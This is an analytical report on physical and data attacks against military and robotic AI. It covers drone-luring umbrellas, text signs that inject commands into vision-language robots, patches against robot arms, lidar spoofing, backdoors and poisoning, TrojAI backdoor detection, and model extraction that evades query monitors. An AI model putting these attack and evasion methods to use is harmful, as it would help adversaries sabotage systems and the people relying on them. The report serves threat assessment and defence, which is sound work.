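The report concludes that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and it gives three reasons. The best supported is that attacks are difficult to deliver, as the experiments with the Jeep and the failed audio transmission showed. The second is that attackers need a great deal of knowledge, which fits poorly with the CIFAR-10 results, where they needed almost none. The third is that older methods are often cheaper and more effective, but the team compared them directly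 only for audio. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* acknowledges that the team never compared patches with ordinary camouflage.

The report's closing description calls such attacks "operationally infeasible" without qualification, while the online summary by Zhang and colleagues applies the phrase only to "many" of them. The experiments support only the weaker claim, because they covered few models and attacks, mostly on small public datasets, and used methods available by 2021.

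The team left out decoys, citing limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference. The omission matters because the main on-screen effect of the patch on the Humvee model was to produce many false boxes, which would be useful to a Red that wanted to exhaust Blue's analysts. The team notes that decoys would also give Blue examples to train on. Interest in deception continues. Defense One (2025) describes Chinese military ideas for saturation attacks that tie up an opponent's computing power, and a later RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), recommends that US forces look for ways to use AI in deception.

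On retraining, Zhang and colleagues draw on the electronic warfare of the Second World War, in which each side kept defeating the other's radars and the faster one to adapt gained the advantage. They estimate that Blue would need days to weeks to develop a fix and hours to install it. But Blue must first notice the attack, which they say depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. If an attack succeeds in hiding something, there is no detection to investigate. They therefore recommend support teams that watch the models for patterns of failure. They also want the military to reproduce published attacks itself, because they failed to replicate some and suspect that the researchers had picked their best examples.

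Later writers have mostly repeated the conclusion, sometimes in a stronger form. In *Adversarial AI* (2023), Hinton, then a British Army officer on a fellowship at the think tank RUSI, presents the 3.3 seconds as the result of an experiment with patches worked into camouflage paint, although the figure was calculated and no vehicle was painted. In *Adversarial AI Concerns in Air Warfare Platforms* (2025), Singh, a retired Indian air marshal, reports that RAND found attacks "intended to deceive" infeasible, although RAND had set aside deception, which was half of the problem. He still warns air forces against complacency. Smith and Ingram cite the study for the narrower point that academic attacks may fail in real situations.

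DARPA's *SABER* introduces a programme to test the US military's own battlefield AI. It draws on similar evidence to RAND's but concludes that the risks "remain largely unknown", because nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. This is the safer reading of the Jeep trial, in which one team's patches failed under conditions that were also poor for the detectors. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that researchers have yet to fully explore how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm. RAND tested each of its attacks separately.

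## Experiments on drones and ground robots

RAND's detectors only had to find a Jeep, and their output did not affect what the camera recorded next. A robot moves in response to what its model detects, so an error changes the next image. If the model places a target too far to the left, for example, the robot turns left and records its next image from a new position. Engineers call this a closed loop. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, argues that errors in perception spread into planning and action and grow along the way. In experiments, however, robots have also corrected such errors before they did any harm.

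### Errors that grow and errors that fade

A simple formula shows how both can happen. Let e be the robot's distance from its intended path, u the error that an attack adds at each step, and g the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks between steps:

eₜ₊₁ = g × eₜ + u

Suppose the attack adds 1 centimetre of error per step. If the robot corrects half of its existing error at each step (g = 0.5), the error levels off at 2 centimetres. If each error instead leads the robot to a view that its model handles slightly worse (g = 1.1), the error exceeds 1.6 metres after 30 steps and keeps growing even after the attack stops.

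*PASA-KV* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on a simulated robot arm. The researchers placed a patch in the camera image for the arm's first decision only, then removed it. The model then chose almost the same movement for any given view as it normally would, but the arm was already in a different position, and its path stayed different from that of an undisturbed run. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the arm recovered more easily in some tasks that required short, tightly constrained movements, because it could correct small deviations before it finished.

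An attack on a robot has to be judged by what the robot does, such as crashing, landing in the wrong place or failing a task. Wu and colleagues tested a simpler measure, ranking six attacks by how much each changed the model's planned movements. This roughly matched the ranking by number of failed tasks, but it put 3 of the 15 pairs of attacks in the wrong order.

### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

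Many consumer drones can follow a person automatically. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, attacked this function with a patterned umbrella. The person being followed opens the umbrella and points it at the drone, which then flies closer than it should.

The attack exploits the way these drones keep their distance. The tracker stores a picture of the person at the start and draws a box around the best match in each new frame. Many drones do not measure the distance to the person. They fly forward when the box becomes smaller and back when it becomes larger. The umbrella's pattern makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella, so the person seems to be moving away and the drone follows. The distance at which it should stop is

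d = λ × r × d₀

where d₀ is the starting distance, λ the umbrella's size relative to the person, and r the share of the umbrella's length that the box covers. With an umbrella two thirds as tall as the person and a box covering half of it, a drone that starts at 12 metres stops at 4.

Xie and colleagues also designed a pattern that makes the box shrink further as the drone approaches. Against two trackers whose weights they had, this pattern brought the drone within half a metre in every trial, which no pattern without the feature did. For safety, somebody carried the drone forward by hand in these trials instead of flying it, and stopped when the box returned to its original size. The team also reports that every trial, with either kind of pattern, ended within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but the shortest starting distance was 6 metres, already within that range.

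The team did fly three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing their software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 80% |

The Neo and the HoverAir therefore had less than 2 metres to cover before they crashed. Xie and colleagues suspect that these two very light drones lack the tracking checks that the Mini 4 Pro performs. The crash rate is also uncertain, because six crashes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate of about 26 to 88 percent.

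The controller's screen during one Mini 4 Pro flight shows the tracking box shrinking onto a small part of the umbrella while the drone descends and flies forward at 5 metres a second, which confirms the mechanism. In a separate demonstration, the team drew in a Mini 4 Pro and caught it with a net gun.

Only one of the umbrellas deceived the commercial drones, and its pattern resembles a standing person. The other umbrellas failed, so a conspicuous pattern is not enough, but the successful one might have worked simply as a decoy picture of a person. In tests on recorded video, the team compared its patterns with photographs of the person being followed. Against the tracker the successful umbrella was designed for, this type of pattern scored 42 percent and the photographs 46 percent. The score is an average over stricter and looser limits on the size of the tracker's box, and a box that always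 covered half the umbrella would score about 50. The main results include no flights with a photograph on the umbrella, which could have settled whether the pattern works better than a photograph.

Transfer between trackers was weak. On trackers other than the one they were designed for, patterns averaged 13 percent without progressive shrinking and 4 percent with it. Progressive shrinking, which brought the drone within arm's reach in the white-box trials, thus made the patterns more dependent on a particular tracker.

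The team also tried three defences that look for inconsistencies over time. PercepGuard checks whether the box changes and moves as a pedestrian's would. It detected 61 percent of attacks at first, but only 3 percent after the team redesigned the pattern to evade it. VOGUES compares the tracker's output with that of a separate detector and a model of human posture. It still detected 52 percent of attacks after a redesign, down from 89 percent, but an ordinary umbrella set it off 66 percent of the time, so an operator would soon learn to ignore its alarms in the rain. VisionGuard monitors the drone's own motion and missed the attack at every setting, though the team tested it on only one simulated attack of about 130 frames. The tests of PercepGuard and VOGUES used recorded video and assumed that the attacker knew both the tracker and the defence.

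### Signs that a robot obeys

Some newer robots use a large vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text. Because such a model can read text in images, an attacker can try to give it written commands. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs with such commands in view of a robot's camera. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats an outsider's text as an instruction. People can read the signs, and the attacker does not need the model's weights. However, Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the robot's task and the developers' standing instructions to the model, and can query the same model beforehand.

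The experiments used images to test three tasks: choosing a roof for an emergency landing, driving, and finding a particular police car from the air. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, and InternVL, a smaller model with downloadable weights. The figures below come from images that were not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
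|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. InternVL often gave that answer even when no sign was present, so the signs added only 18 to 52 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to its better ability to read text. If they are right, a more capable model could be easier to mislead with signs unless its developers train it to distrust text on them.

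The landing task also ran in a closed loop in a flight simulator. Without a sign, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When the debris-covered roof had a sign declaring it safe, the drone landed there in 92 percent of runs, even though its height and angle and the lighting kept changing.

For a physical test, the team placed a small robot car behind another one, so that the right command was to stop. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 4 percent of cases without a sign, 88 percent with a printed sign on the car in front, and 93 percent with the sign beside it. For InternVL, the rates were 17, 54 and 42 percent. The team calculated these figures from the models' answers to photographs taken under different conditions, so they are rates of bad commands, not collisions. In one explanation, GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision but recommended proceeding because the sign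 suggested it was safe.

Signs do not always work. In two of the paper's examples, the driving model stopped for pedestrians despite a sign. Commands in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders may not understand what a sign is for. The police-car test is closer to ordinary deception, since the sign put the police department's name on a civilian car, which might also have misled a human searcher.

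Burbano and colleagues discuss defences but did not test any. Software could filter text out of the image, or developers could train the model to disregard it. Filtering would also prevent a robot from reading signs it needs, such as those held up by road workers. A robot could require proof of who gave an instruction, but this works only where it has a fixed set of trusted people, which is not the case on a public street.

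### Robot arms in simulation and in the laboratory

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. It may have no separate detector whose label an attacker could change, so researchers try to make the whole task fail. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a patterned 6-centimetre ball among the objects on a robot's table. They computed the pattern in a simulator by querying two models, RDT and Pi0, then printed the ball and tested it with a real two-armed robot. Wang and colleagues mounted a printed patch 18 centimetres square, facing the camera above a single robot arm. Wu and colleagues attacked "world action models", which link the choice of movements to an internal representation of the scene.

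| Study | Attacker's knowledge | Result in simulation | Tasks completed by a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Queries only | Success down by 32 and 40 percentage points on a clear table | From 43 to 18% (RDT) and from 60 to 28% (Pi0) |
| Wang and colleagues | Part of the model's internal data and the opening of the task | 73–91% of attempts failed | From 72 to 12% and from 58 to 8% on two tasks |
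| Wu and colleagues | White-box | Success down from 92 to 0% for one model | None of 10 attempts on each of three tasks |

On the five tasks that Yang and colleagues tried both in simulation and on real robots, the drop in success on the real robots was about four fifths of the drop in simulation. Printed patches outdoors usually lost much more of their effect. The laboratory is easier for the attacker because the cameras are near the table and the attacker can choose where to put the object. Laboratory results still vary. *AttackVLA* (2025) tested an earlier patch attack on a real arm and found a success rate of 42.5 percent, lower than in simulation.

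Yang's and Wang's teams report no trials with a plain ball or a blank board, which might also disturb a robot. Clutter and changes in lighting alone cut the success of Yang's simulated robots to about a third. Some of their other results still suggest that the pattern matters. When they computed it with only their weakest attack goal, success fell by 8 to 12 points, compared with 31 to 40 for the full attack. A plain ball would probably reduce success by no more than the weaker pattern did.

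The failure rates also include mistakes the robot would have made anyway. On the real arm, 88 and 92 percent of attempts failed with Wang's patch, compared with 28 and 42 percent without it. A robot that fails this often without an attack is a poor stand-in for one reliable enough for military missions.

Vulnerability also differs greatly between models. One method cut the success rate of one of Wu's simulated models from 92 percent to zero, but lowered two others only from 92 to 87 percent and from 97 to 89 percent. Yang's ball lowered success by 31 to 40 points when it was visible to all three cameras, but by only 14 to 19 when it was visible to one. Blurring or compressing the images helped much less, and Wang's patch still caused failure in about 80 percent of simulated attempts.

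*AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) slightly changes an object's shape so that a robot's chosen grip needs more force to lift it or slips more easily. The attack targets the grip itself because fooling a network that rates possible grips does not necessarily spoil the grip, as the network's score does not always predict whether a grip will hold. The attack would also work against a robot without a neural network, so it is closer to physical sabotage than to an adversarial example.

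### Lidar and navigation

Self-driving cars and many ground robots use lidar to measure their surroundings. An attacker can aim a laser at the sensor to add false points to its picture, or send rapid pulses that drown out the real echoes and make an object disappear from the picture. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) studies a simpler attack that uses mirrors.

Whether such an attack causes a crash depends on the rest of the vehicle. *SoK* traces how losing an object can lead to a collision. The vehicle must rely mainly on lidar when it combines its sensors, so that a camera or radar does not overrule the lidar. The object must be close and moving, and the attack must last long enough for the planner to act on the error. Attacks can also cause harm by slowing the processing of lidar data, because the vehicle may then detect an object correctly but too late to react.

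*ATLAS: A Large-Scale Evaluation Benchmark for Adversarial LiDAR Perception* (2026, unrelated to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue) applies simulated spoofing to recordings of 195 real drives, which contain more than 460,000 lidar scans. It tests detectors that combine several scans, and it evaluates the start of an attack, when the stored scans are still clean, separately from the later stage, when false points have accumulated. It bases its point-removal rates on physical tests. Because a recorded car cannot brake or swerve in response to an attack, the benchmark shows what the detector misses but not where the vehicle would end up.

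A robot without GPS often relies on simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), building a map while working out its own position on it. A SLAM error can be worse than a missed object because the robot uses its estimated position to interpret everything that follows. According to *SoK*, a sustained attack on lidar-based SLAM can make a vehicle drift off course, again provided that lidar dominates the sensor fusion. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) develops a spoofing attack on lidar-based SLAM that is meant to work in any surroundings. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which printed patches disrupted camera-based SLAM.

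### Opponents that learn

Engineers train some robot controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. The trained program, called a policy, chooses an action for each situation. *ASGARD* (2026) lists several ways to attack a drone's policy, such as spoofing its sensors, manipulating its training environment or altering the commands it sends. It reviews simulated attacks on commands in which one attacker treats each step separately and another uses a model of the robot's motion to plan several steps ahead. Both made the robot perform worse. In another study, further training against such an attacker reduced the attacker's success but did not eliminate it. To alter a drone's commands, an opponent must already have access to its control system.

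In *Adversarial Policies*, first posted in 2019, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested whether an attacker without that access could defeat a trained policy just by moving in unusual ways. In simulated contests between two humanoid figures, they froze the victim's policy and trained an opponent against it. In one contest, the opponent was supposed to block a runner. It learned to collapse and flail on the ground, and the runner often fell over without being touched. The runner did much better when the researchers hid the opponent's movements from it, which indicates that the attack worked through what the runner observed and not through physical strength.

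This is a plausible model for combat between machines, since each side controls its own movements and needs no access to the other's sensors. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to settings with several parties, where the attacker acts through an agent that is not the victim's opponent. Research on swarms is at an earlier stage. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites attacks on teams of cooperating agents, including the backdoors MARNet and Blast. Tests on real swarms are hard to find in the open literature.

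In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams entered automated pilots in simulated dogfights based on the flight characteristics of an F-16. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one pilot that switched between policies trained for different parts of a fight. The trials measured how well the pilots flew, but did not test whether someone could train an opponent to exploit one of them. Such an opponent would have to practise against the pilot or a good copy of it, probably in many simulated fights. Keeping the pilot's policy secret makes this harder, though recordings of the aircraft in action could help an enemy imitate it.

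### From consumer drones to military ones

The umbrella would matter most against small surveillance drones that follow a person at close range. Soldiers in Ukraine fly consumer quadcopters, but they usually control them by hand. The team designed its attack for distances of up to 20 metres and thinks it might work at 30 or 40. At RAND's example altitude of 25,000 feet, the umbrella would hardly be visible. Against an armed drone, the attack would be counterproductive because it would bring the explosive closer to the person under the umbrella.

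Scaleout's software shares this more general weakness because it also infers distance from the size of a target's bounding box, then uses that distance to calculate the target's position on the ground. A pattern that halved the height of the box would double the estimated distance, so the drone would place the target well behind its real position. Averaging over many frames, as Scaleout's software does, would not help if the error persisted. A drone could avoid the error by measuring distance with a laser or radar. Nobody has published a test of such an attack on military software of this type.

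Written signs are a smaller danger to most current military drones. The Karlskoga drone carried a small detector that cannot read text, and Burbano and colleagues note that their attack works only on systems with a vision-language model. Unlike on a public street, only a fixed group of people is entitled to give orders in an army, so its engineers can design a drone to accept commands only over an authenticated link. They would still need to stop text in the scene from influencing the model's decisions, and reading is useful to a reconnaissance drone, for example to identify the markings on a vehicle.

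Keeping models secret would hinder most of the other attacks. Wang's and Wu's teams used information from inside the models they attacked, and Yang's ball took about a week of computing for each combination of model and task. An enemy without a captured drone would have to develop an attack on another model and hope it transferred, which worked poorly for the umbrella. But secrecy protects less if a military adapts a public model, since an attacker can practise on the original. It also doesn't protect against accidental weaknesses like those that let US Marines sneak past a DARPA robot in improvised disguises. DARPA plans to attack military ground and air vehicles in tests under its SABER programme, which could provide more direct evidence.

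A human operator might stop some of these attacks. Xie and colleagues chose to draw the drone in partly because an operator can reselect the target if the tracker loses it. Neither their study nor Burbano's measured how often an operator would notice the attack and take over. An attentive pilot might spot the shrinking box on the controller's screen. But at the 5 metres a second recorded in the Mini 4 Pro flight, the drone would cover 12 metres in 2.4 seconds, leaving little time to react for someone who is also watching other drones.

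## Experiments on poisoned data, hidden triggers and stolen models

Keeping a model secret does not help against an opponent who influenced how it was made. An attacker who plants a backdoor does the hard work before deployment, and afterwards only has to show the trigger to the sensor. Unlike an adversarial patch, which has to be designed to suit the model, the trigger works because the attacker has already made the model respond to it.

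### How a network learns a hidden rule

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a small pattern to some training images and mislabeling them. In the first known case, which Drenkow and colleagues date to 2019, a pattern in a picture of a handwritten digit made the classifier add one to the number.

A toy model shows why a few such images can be enough. Suppose a classifier gives an image x the score

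s(x) = s₀(x) + w × t(x)

and outputs "vehicle" if the score is above zero. Here s₀ is the score from ordinary features, t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and w is a weight that training has to set. The training set has 10,000 images, and the attacker has put the trigger on 100 pictures of vehicles and labelled them "no vehicle". In the other 9,900 images t is zero, so they have no influence on w. The 100 altered images alone determine it, and they all push it down. If a vehicle normally scores 3 and training settles on w = −8, the same vehicle with the trigger scores −5 and the classifier misses it.

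Ordinary testing does not reveal the rule because the test images do not contain the trigger. The model scores as well on them as a clean model would, and a tester would have to guess the trigger to see anything wrong.

Unlike the toy model, real networks have no separate weight for the trigger, but they can learn more selective rules. Drenkow's team at APL, the Johns Hopkins laboratory, trained a common object detector to label a person as a "teddy bear" when a bull's-eye pattern appeared with them. The pattern did not affect other objects. In Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*, the research manager Mike Wolmetz said that one researcher had planted an early version in a few hours and called it "completely undetectable, for now". The team gives no success rate or working distance, so the demonstration shows that a physical trigger is quick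 to plant, but not how reliably a drone's camera would pick it up.

### Clothing as a trigger

Ordinary clothes can also serve as a trigger. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a self-driving car overlook everyone in a certain uniform. The researchers collected about 11,800 images with T-shirts and hats as triggers. They reported that the detector's box around a person vanished when the person was near the chosen garment. They tested whether an attacker could plant the backdoor through a contractor who supplies data, a contractor who supplies the model, or a pretrained model.

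In an article quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, explains that a trigger must be rare in normal use, or people will notice the failures. A standard uniform would therefore be a poor trigger against a military detector. An army tests its detectors on pictures of enemy soldiers, so a model that missed their uniform would fail at once. IARPA's example is a military patch that triggers a backdoor in software for telling soldiers from civilians. A patch that soldiers first wore on the morning of an attack would be harder to catch in testing.

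### TrojAI's search for hidden triggers

IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started work in 2020, aiming to develop software that finds backdoors in a model before anyone deploys it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe a buyer who receives a finished model but cannot inspect how the supplier trained it. The programme's test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams received some of these models, were told which had backdoors, and used them to build detection software. NIST then ran the software on models the teams had not seen, using machines cut off from the internet.

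The teams settled on two methods. One is weight analysis, which computes statistics for each layer's weights, such as the mean and the largest value, and trains a simple classifier on them to separate clean models from poisoned ones. It is fast and can work without images, but it needs similar models already known to be clean or poisoned.

Trigger inversion searches a model for a hidden trigger. A program adjusts a small pattern until it makes the model give a chosen wrong answer on many inputs, then checks whether the pattern works suspiciously well. Designing an adversarial patch involves nearly the same calculation, so trigger inversion causes false alarms on clean models. Patches can succeed more than half the time against clean object detectors, while the patterns recovered from real triggers often succeed only 50 to 70 percent of the time.

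Each score below is the probability that a detection program rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more likely to be poisoned than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1. The score is not the share of backdoors that the program catches.

| Round | Type of model | Trigger inversion, best team | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to February 2021, four rounds | Image classification | 0.91–0.93 | – |
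| March 2021 to January 2022, five rounds | Text | 0.92–0.95 | – |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | – |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 | – |
| December 2022 | Malware in PDF files | – | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July and August 2023, two rounds | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 in both | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| August 2023 | Text | – | 0.95 |
| November 2023 | Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
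| February 2024 | Network traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 | – |

The object detection rounds are the closest to drone software. Scanners built for image classifiers took an average of 50 hours to scan one object detector, far over the ten-minute limit. A Purdue University program called ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds because it narrowed down the objects and labels it had to try. The perfect score on language models is limited evidence because the test set held only 12 of them.

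A buyer would also face more false alarms than these scores suggest, because far fewer than half of real models are likely to have backdoors. If 10 models in 1,000 were poisoned, a program that flags 90 percent of poisoned models and 10 percent of clean ones would raise 108 alarms, of which 9 would be correct.

The detection programs often did worse outside the round their teams built them for. One team's entries did well on the image classifiers of February 2021 but poorly on those of the two earlier rounds. Attackers can also adapt to detection methods such as trigger inversion. A backdoored model's output often changes only gradually as the trigger is slightly altered, which helps trigger inversion find the trigger. Researchers in the programme designed an attack called GRASP that removes this advantage, and it evaded trigger inversion.

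Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. The programme scored attempts by

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

where A is the trigger's success rate and C the accuracy on clean data, before (0) and after (1) the repair. Cutting the trigger's success from 100 to 10 percent while accuracy falls from 90 to 81 percent gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On image classifiers, one method scored at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for simply pruning the weights. It did not repair the model but corrected its internal signals for each image, by comparison with 300 reference images.

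In a table of results for language models from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66 percent of the time. The score overstates the entry's success because the formula counts the first factor as 1 for clean models. Judging from the table's averages, 9 of the 21 models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

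### How few examples, and whether retraining removes them

Most of the newest experiments on how much poison an attack needs use language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly the same, even though the largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest. In the toy model, images without the trigger did not affect the weight w, which may explain this result. If the result also holds for object detectors, which Souly and colleagues did not test, a developer could not dilute the poison by adding more clean pictures.

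An attacker may need to poison only a tiny share of a model's training data. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of a language model's initial training data. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the model's safety training. For the simplest attack, which makes the model useless when the trigger appears, 0.001 percent was enough.

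Many developers fine-tune a downloaded model, meaning they retrain it on their own clean data, but this may not remove a backdoor. In the toy model, the trigger never appears in clean data, so fine-tuning leaves w unchanged and the backdoor intact. In a real network the backdoor shares weights with ordinary features, so fine-tuning may disturb it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites *Fine-Pruning*, a 2018 study of image models, which found that fine-tuning or pruning alone may not be enough, but that the two together can weaken or remove some backdoors. The 2026 paper itself tested language models that operate software tools, and found that fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened others, left some intact and rerouted the rest.

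*Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors in such agents survived fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. But the researchers had planted the backdoors using training data that was 25 or 50 percent poisoned, far more than an attacker could easily hide. A method they tested for detecting suspicious changes in the weights raised very many false alarms.

Attackers can also design a backdoor to survive further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests one such method, P-Trojan, by fine-tuning the backdoored model first on clean data for the original task, then on programming and mathematics. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), P-Trojan chooses trigger words so that learning the backdoor changes the model in a similar direction to learning the normal task. Later training on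 the normal task is then less likely to undo the backdoor.

A developer can instead train a new "student" model to copy the old one's outputs on clean images, a common way to make a model small enough for a drone. An ordinary backdoor seldom passes to the student, because the student isn't trained on the old model's responses to the trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) presents an attack on image classifiers in which the backdoor can pass to the student, because it is built from features that also occur in clean images. This happens only if the student's training images contain those features, so an army that used its own aerial pictures might escape the backdoor by chance.

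### Where a military developer is exposed

Smith and Ingram point out that most organisations rely on public or commercial datasets because collecting and labelling data is expensive. Parts of some large datasets are hosted on separate web domains, which can expire. The security researcher Will Pearce explained in 2023 that an attacker could buy an expired domain and replace its contents, and developers who still trusted the address would download the new files.

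A contractor who labels images can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels. Smith and Ingram cite a 2023 study that inserted triggers this way, and the trigger can be something already in the scene, such as a red car. A labeller could, for example, mark every launcher parked beside a red car as a lorry. The army could catch this by having a second person relabel a sample of the images, but only if the sample included enough of those scenes.

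A contractor who supplies the finished model can change its weights directly, so the contractor does not need to poison the training data. Reese and colleagues describe a method called BadEdit that planted backdoors in two language models with only 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions. The triggers often worked nearly every time, and the models' normal performance dropped negligibly. If the contractor started from a public model, the buyer can compare the two sets of weights. TrojAI's teams found backdoors much more easily when they had the original model for comparison. Comparison does not help if the public model was already poisoned.

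When a unit retrains its detector on pictures from the field, its enemy controls part of the scene but not the labels. Two TrojAI rounds show how an attacker can plant a trigger without changing the labels. In one, on network traffic, the test team inserted a trigger into harmless traffic and kept the correct label. The model learned to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless traffic, so an attacker could add it to malicious traffic to get past the model. An army could try the same thing by painting a distinctive mark on civilian lorries for some weeks, waiting for the other side to photograph them and retrain, and then painting the mark on a launcher.

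The network traffic round had the lowest detection scores in the table, about 0.7. But the Android round also used correctly labelled poison, and both methods scored 0.99 there, so correct labels alone do not make a backdoor hard to find. In both rounds the test team could insert exactly the trigger it wanted. A painted mark, by contrast, would look different in every photograph, and the army could not know when the enemy had retrained or on which pictures.

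### Copying a model with 400 clients

Many machines on a military network may share an AI service, and each can send it queries, whereas a detector on board a drone serves only that drone. *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, by researchers at Thales in Germany and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tests whether a group of compromised machines could copy the model behind such a service unnoticed. The team presented the work at a military communications conference in Bath in May 2026.

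The defence in the test, PRADA, monitors the intervals between a client's successive queries. In normal use these intervals follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when they no longer do. It needs at least 50 queries from a client to run its statistical test. The attackers could make up to 2,500 queries to a model that reads handwritten digits.

| Attack and defence | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of attack queries detected | Combined score (F1) |
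|---|---|---|---|
| One client, PRADA on each client | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients, PRADA on each client | – | 0% | 0% |
| 400 clients, PRADA on all queries together | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| The same, with 99% harmless queries mixed in | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

With 400 clients taking turns, each sent only six or seven queries, so PRADA never began its test on any of them. Fifty-two clients would have been enough, since each would still have sent fewer than 50 queries.

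Pooling all the queries made the attack detectable again until the attackers mixed their queries with harmless ones. The defence still caught nearly every attack query, but only because it flagged almost everything. If 1 percent of queries are hostile, only 1 percent of the flags will be correct when a program flags every query, which is the figure in the table. Operators would have to turn off the defence or block their own users.

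Attackers who mix in harmless queries at that ratio need about 250,000 queries in total to send 2,500 hostile ones, and a simple limit on each client's daily queries would slow them down. Taking over 52 machines on a military network is also harder than renting a botnet on the internet. The study measures detection but does not report how accurate the stolen copies were, and a digit reader is much easier to copy than a detector for satellite images. It does show convincingly that a defence which watches one client at a time fails against a coordinated group, because that result follows from the 50-query minimum and not from the model.

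The researchers recommend that defenders track how much all the queries together reveal about the model, regardless of who sends them, but they did not build or test such a defence.

### Decision-support systems and seeded sources

Military decision-support systems such as Maven combine many kinds of data to suggest targets or explain events. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that these systems generally work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix secret intelligence with commercial and open sources. Open sources are easier to corrupt because anyone can publish a forged document or synthetic photograph, while an opponent would struggle to plant a false record in a satellite archive.

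Such a forgery can take effect without entering the training data. Many systems built on language models search a collection of documents each time they answer a question, so a planted document can influence the next answer. Reese and colleagues cite two demonstrations on AI agents. In AgentPoison, attackers planted malicious examples in the collection an agent consults. In MINJA, they planted false records in an agent's memory just by interacting with it, without permission to edit the memory. A false record can keep misleading the agent in later tasks, but it is easier to find than a backdoor because it is readable text. If the system shows its sources, an analyst can trace a strange conclusion to the planted document and delete it.

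In a recent case, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open-source data led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Homeland Security Newswire uses the case to illustrate the risk of combining sources, not as an example of poisoning. The case shows that a wrong conclusion can come close to causing military action, whether or not an opponent caused the error.

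Forged documents misled intelligence officers long before AI, and a forgery good enough to convince an analyst does not exploit any weakness in a model. The newer danger is that an opponent can generate thousands of documents that support one another, and a system that treats agreement between sources as evidence may give them more weight than it would give one good forgery.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

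Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild" in AI of any kind. They also ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Their account of real incidents includes no military model, so there appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone poisoning one.

The reported real-world incidents are cruder than the experiments. Spammers have poisoned Gmail's filter by gradually shifting what it accepts. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing its code. Former Tesla employees and a Google employee are accused of taking source code or trade secrets. They already had access to the files, so they did not need to query a model thousands of times.

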